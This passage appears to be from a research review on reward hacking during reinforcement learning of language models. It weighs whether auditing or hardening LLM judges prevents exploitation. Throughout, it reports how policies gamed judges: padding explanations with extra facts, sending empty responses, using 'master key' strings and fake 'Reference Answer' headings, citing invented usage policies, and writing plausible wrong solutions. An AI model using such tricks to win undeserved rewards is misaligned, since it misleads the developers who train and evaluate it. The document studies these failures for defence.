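*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on propensity, or how often a policy cheats before training. It tracked 325 training runs on coding problems, with policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded when each policy cheated in at least half of its responses. A policy that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that cheated less. The timing also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and it differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

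This is consistent with the exposure result, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within one run under fixed settings, whereas Deng and colleagues compared the timing of cheating across different settings and policies. Exposure may be a good predictor of which patterns win within a run but a poor predictor of timing when settings and policies differ. To predict timing, Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and applied it to the larger model under eight new sets of conditions. The simulator's median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs under the new conditions.

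### An audit with an exact gold check

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether auditing the grader alone can predict what training will do. The models they trained explained decisions made by access-control rules, such as why a request to use a tool was blocked. For each decision, a program can list every minimal set of facts that determines it, so the program can score exactly how well an explanation cites the facts that mattered.

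The researchers weakened this exact grader in seven ways. Before training, they wrote explanations of known quality, some accurate, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant facts, and used them to measure each weakened grader's selection error and signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations. The signed gap shows whether its scores are too high or too low on average.

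One weakened grader checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra facts. It ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time and tended to score too high. The policy learned to cite unnecessary facts, as the audit implied, and by the end of one run it was citing between eight and nine facts out of ten. On new cases the weakened grader gave the policy 0.94, while its score from the exact grader had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader instead raised that score to 0.871.

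Here a crafted response did predict the learned exploit, probably because padding was easy to reach. The starting policy already cited around five or six facts and could add more one at a time. The crafted probes in this audit were exaggerated versions of ordinary answers, unlike a lone "{" or a system notice.

Only one of the seven weakened graders used an LLM judge, a Claude Haiku model that identified which facts an explanation cited. Before training, it scored the policy's explanations at 0.884, compared with an exact score of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit suggested otherwise, because the judge's selection error was only 9.0% and its scores were slightly too low on average. The policy finished at 0.865, level with exact training. A judge can thus inflate scores without causing harm if it still ranks responses in nearly the right order,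 though the evidence here is a single run of 150 steps.

The audit predicted the direction of the damage better than its size. In the original runs, training with the sufficiency grader produced an exact score 0.218 lower than exact training did. In ten replications with other software, models and settings, the score was always lower, but by 0.017 to 0.096, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference in size.

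## Hardening the judge: does removing known exploits protect training?

Developers usually try to close the loopholes they find in a judge, and the results test whether crafted and learned exploits depend on the same weaknesses. If they do, retraining the judge to reject crafted exploits should also help prevent exploitation by a policy that has never seen them. Otherwise, the policy should find other ways to get undeserved rewards.

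Testing whether hardening a judge protects training requires a new training run against the hardened judge, which many studies don't do. It also requires a comparison run in which the policy exploits the original judge, because some judges have serious known flaws that policies don't exploit during training, even without hardening.

### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues built a hardened judge, Master-RM. They started with 160,000 graded responses, the training data for an existing judge, Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled all these fragments as wrong. One fragment begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". After checking that none of the ten master keys was among the fragments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined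 180,000 examples.

The 7B version accepted the master keys 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any key on any test set. For the 32B version, the figures were 0.8% and 5.4%. The 7B version also agreed with human graders on ordinary responses more often than the untuned Qwen2.5-7B did, so it had not learned to reject everything.

The fragments are all reasoning openers, but the judge also learned to reject symbols. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, while the 7B Master-RM accepted it 0.1% of the time. This is some evidence that reasoning openers and symbols exploit a common weakness.

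However, most of the improvement appeared without training on the fragments. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B accepted the master keys 12.6% of the time, while Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but was trained without the fragments, accepted them 1.1% of the time. The two judges used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Ordinary training in grading may therefore account for much of the improvement, even though the labels for that training came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy had exploited.

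Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use Master-RM as a judge in RLVR, but they tested it only on fixed responses. They did not do the natural test of repeating the collapsed run with Master-RM supplying the rewards.

### Strings that still get through

Li, Wu and Liu tested the strings from their search on the 7B Master-RM. At least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the test set, whereas the ten master keys together fooled it on at most 0.02%. The rate of success against Multi-sub RM was about the same, at 2% to 11%. The 20,000 fragments seem to have helped mainly against master keys and similar strings. Both judges were still far more robust than the general-purpose models, which accepted at least one string on nearly every problem.

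Li, Wu and Liu also hardened three judges of their own, using 10,000 examples for each. Half were correct answers that followed a casual phrase such as "So we get" and were labeled correct. The other half, labeled wrong, was split roughly equally among bare searched strings, ordinary wrong answers, and searched strings inside plausible solutions. The training strings came from models in the same family as the judge, while the main test used strings from other families. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, rather than the whole judge.

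For Qwen3-30B, the share of problems on which at least one string from another family succeeded fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. For Omni-Judge, which is built on a Llama model, it rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. On the test set where the hardened Omni-Judge did worst, 99% of the successful attacks used strings that imitate the prompt's "Reference Answer" heading, a kind very rare among the Llama strings. When Li, Wu and Liu sorted the strings into nine kinds and sampled each kind equally often, the rate dropped to 10.0%.

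They then varied the strings used to harden Omni-Judge. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one string in the pool succeeded.

| Strings used for hardening | Fooled by Llama strings | Fooled by strings from other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| All 265 Llama strings, sampled at random | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| All 265, nine kinds sampled equally | 0.2% | 10.0% |
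| 10, spread across the nine kinds | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 50, spread across the nine kinds | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| The 10 that worked on the most problems | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| The ten master keys | 0.5% | 15.0% |

Hardening a judge on known exploits can evidently make it much more vulnerable to others. After training on the ten most successful strings, Omni-Judge resisted Llama strings almost perfectly but accepted a string from another family on nearly every problem. A developer who tested it only with strings from the original source would have missed this.

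Li, Wu and Liu blame the result for 50 strings on a lack of variety, since 41 of the 50 were of only two kinds. The judge may have learned to reject those kinds and accept most other short text. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The last row also needs a correction, because Li, Wu and Liu describe training on the ten master keys as the Master-RM recipe, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept those keys out of their training data. The 15.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well Master-RM's actual recipe would have worked.

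Hardened judges also did worse when the search was repeated with a new random seed, which produced 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of problems, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.4% in the earlier test. The rates were 8.8% for a hardened Multi-sub RM and 12.3% or 31.0% for Omni-Judge, depending on how Li, Wu and Liu had sampled the strings. The new pool was much larger, so there were more chances to fool a judge on each problem. The individual strings may have been no more effective than before.

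A further search drew candidates from the hardened judges' own predictions. None of 807 attempts fooled Qwen3-30B, but Multi-sub RM accepted 18 of 685 candidates. Fifteen of these gave a wrong answer and then repeated it under a false "Reference Answer" heading. Li, Wu and Liu treat this as a separate type of attack, to be handled by cleaning the input, and did not try to harden the judges against it. A policy could still learn this attack if the judge rewarded it.

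### Training against a hardened judge

Li, Wu and Liu provide the most direct test of whether hardening protects training. They repeated their 20 runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with the hardened Qwen3-30B providing the rewards. They kept the other settings and the collapse threshold of 200 false positives the same.

| Measure | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
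| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct responses, by the rough gold check | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Across both datasets, the number of empty responses the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. The search never tests an empty response, so hardening the judge on the search's results protected it against an exploit that only the policies had found. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for a shared weakness.

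The training runs don't show which part of the hardening was responsible, because they compare only the original judge with the fully hardened one. Besides exploit strings, the hardening examples included ordinary wrong answers to reject and correct ones to accept. A judge hardened on the ordinary answers alone might have learned that a response must contain the right answer, and rejected empty responses for that reason.

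Li, Wu and Liu point out that these runs also don't test their more careful sampling recipe. They hardened the judge with randomly sampled strings, and the two recipes had worked about equally well on Qwen3-30B. They tried to compare the recipes in training with Omni-Judge, where the difference on fixed strings was large, but the policy didn't exploit even the unhardened judge, so neither recipe had anything to prevent.

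Exploitation persisted with a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy, but that policy trained against the original judge, so this is not evidence that hardening failed. Nobody has shown whether hardening would have reduced the false positives. The collapses with General-Verifier also involved a judge that Li, Wu and Liu had not hardened.

### How much a clean run supports

With no collapses in ten runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Pooling both datasets lowers this limit to 14%. The reduction in false positives is better established than the absence of collapses, because it appears across most seeds, not only in the few that collapsed.

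These limits apply only to runs of the same length. Each run lasted 500 steps but generated only 8,000 responses. Huang and colleagues' policy had generated about 460 times as many by the time its exploitation became visible. An exploit that occurs once in a million responses would probably not have appeared in any of the 20 hardened runs.

Hardening can work without making the judge perfect, because GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of all responses to a problem, and hardening lowers an exploit's FPR from 63% to 5%. By the earlier formula, the exploit's average advantage falls from about 1.0 to −0.35, so training suppresses it. But on problems the policy never solves, training still reinforces an exploit with an FPR of 5%. A hardened judge may therefore protect training on problems of moderate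 difficulty but leave the hardest ones exploitable.

The definition of collapse can also miss a policy that has become useless. In one hardened GSM8K run, the policy had stopped writing anything by the end, but the run did not count as a collapse because it had only 68 false positives. The judge did not reward most of the empty responses, which is what hardening should achieve, but the policy was still useless.

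Exploits that look like honest work are even harder to rule out. Some of the remaining false positives were coherent but wrong solutions, such as a calculation of the sine of 600° that placed the angle in the wrong quadrant. On MATH, about 12% of the responses the hardened judge rewarded were wrong according to the rough gold check. A policy could slowly learn to write more of these plausible errors, as Zhou's did, without its responses becoming shorter or strange. False positives did not grow quickly in the hardened runs, so there is no sign that this happened within 500 steps. But a policy with 0.5 billion parameters may be too weak to write convincing wrong solutions.

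In these runs, hardening greatly reduced one kind of exploitation, in which a small policy stops answering. The results don't justify using the hardened judge without a gold check in a much longer run or with a much stronger policy.

### A judge that was robust without patching

Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B-Ia, the larger of the two xVerify judges that had rejected nearly all of their crafted strings. The judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout training, a net difference of at most four responses per 1,000, and the gap did not grow. The policy's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose to 21.7% in the final steps, slightly above the best result with their other judges.

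This result fits the idea that a judge that resists crafted exploits will also resist learned ones. But nobody had patched xVerify against known exploits, and Huang and colleagues attribute its resistance to its format and training objective.

The clean run with xVerify is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the untuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed the same attack tests badly and was not exploited during training either. One clean run with each judge cannot show that xVerify's low FPR prevented exploitation. A better test would use xVerify to train a policy known to exploit other judges, ideally one that already writes "{" fairly often.

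The small gap does not rule out every error either. It is a difference between average rewards, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. GPT-4o also accepts some master keys, so it would have missed part of any exploitation that used them. The rising AIME score makes a large hidden exploit unlikely, but not a minor one.

### Adversarial training of reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to reward models that output a number. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write poor responses that the reward model scores highly, then adds these responses to the reward model's training data as bad examples. The researchers found that training policies was more stable with the hardened reward model than with a conventionally trained one.

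This method should come closer to the exploits that matter, because it uses reinforcement learning to find them. A policy in ordinary training starts from similar behavior and learns in a similar way, so it is more likely to reach the exploits this method finds than a system notice that a researcher thought of. However, the adversary searches specifically for poor responses with high scores, while an ordinary policy may earn the same scores through a mixture of real improvement and mild exaggeration.

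*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025) describes REFORM, a method for hardening a reward model without training an adversary. REFORM uses the reward model to steer a language model's word choices toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then adds those responses to the reward model's training data. In the paper's experiments, this made the reward model more robust and preserved the quality of policies trained with it. This suggests that REFORM does little harm to ordinary training. Showing that it prevents exploitation would require an experiment in which policies clearly exploit the original reward model, but policies trained for just as long with the repaired one do not exploit it.

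### Patches for exploits already seen

Retraining is expensive, so developers often add a rule or an instruction instead. After its agents learned to overwhelm the judge with complex code in their tool calls, Meta's Gaia2 team added a style check to catch that kind of output. Because the patch responded to a learned exploit, it could address a pattern that none of the crafted lists contained. However, agents may find another way to confuse the judge that passes the style check.

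When Lyu and colleagues used rules to block individual patterns, policies soon adopted others. Similarly, in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a penalty for copying reduced copying but left many of the answers empty of content.

Cleaning the judge's input has a related weakness, which is that a filter cannot remove ordinary phrases such as "Okay," without also deleting parts of legitimate solutions. Li, Wu and Liu removed chat markers from the searched strings and standardized the spacing before showing them to the unhardened Qwen3-30B. At least one string succeeded on 97% of problems, compared with 96% without the cleaning.

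After preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues added a rule and some formatting to the judge's prompt, meant to prevent text designed to raise scores. These safeguards were in place before the gold judge produced the scores used to train the smaller judges, so they influenced that training as well as the final evaluation. In runs of up to 1,200 steps, policies still learned to cite invented usage policies.

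The experiment had no matching run without the safeguards, so it cannot show whether they pushed the trained models toward this strategy or merely failed to stop it. The safeguards may have worked well against the text they were designed to block. An invented policy is harder to exclude with a general rule, because the judge has to recognize that the policy is false before it can recognize the refusal as an attempt to raise the score.
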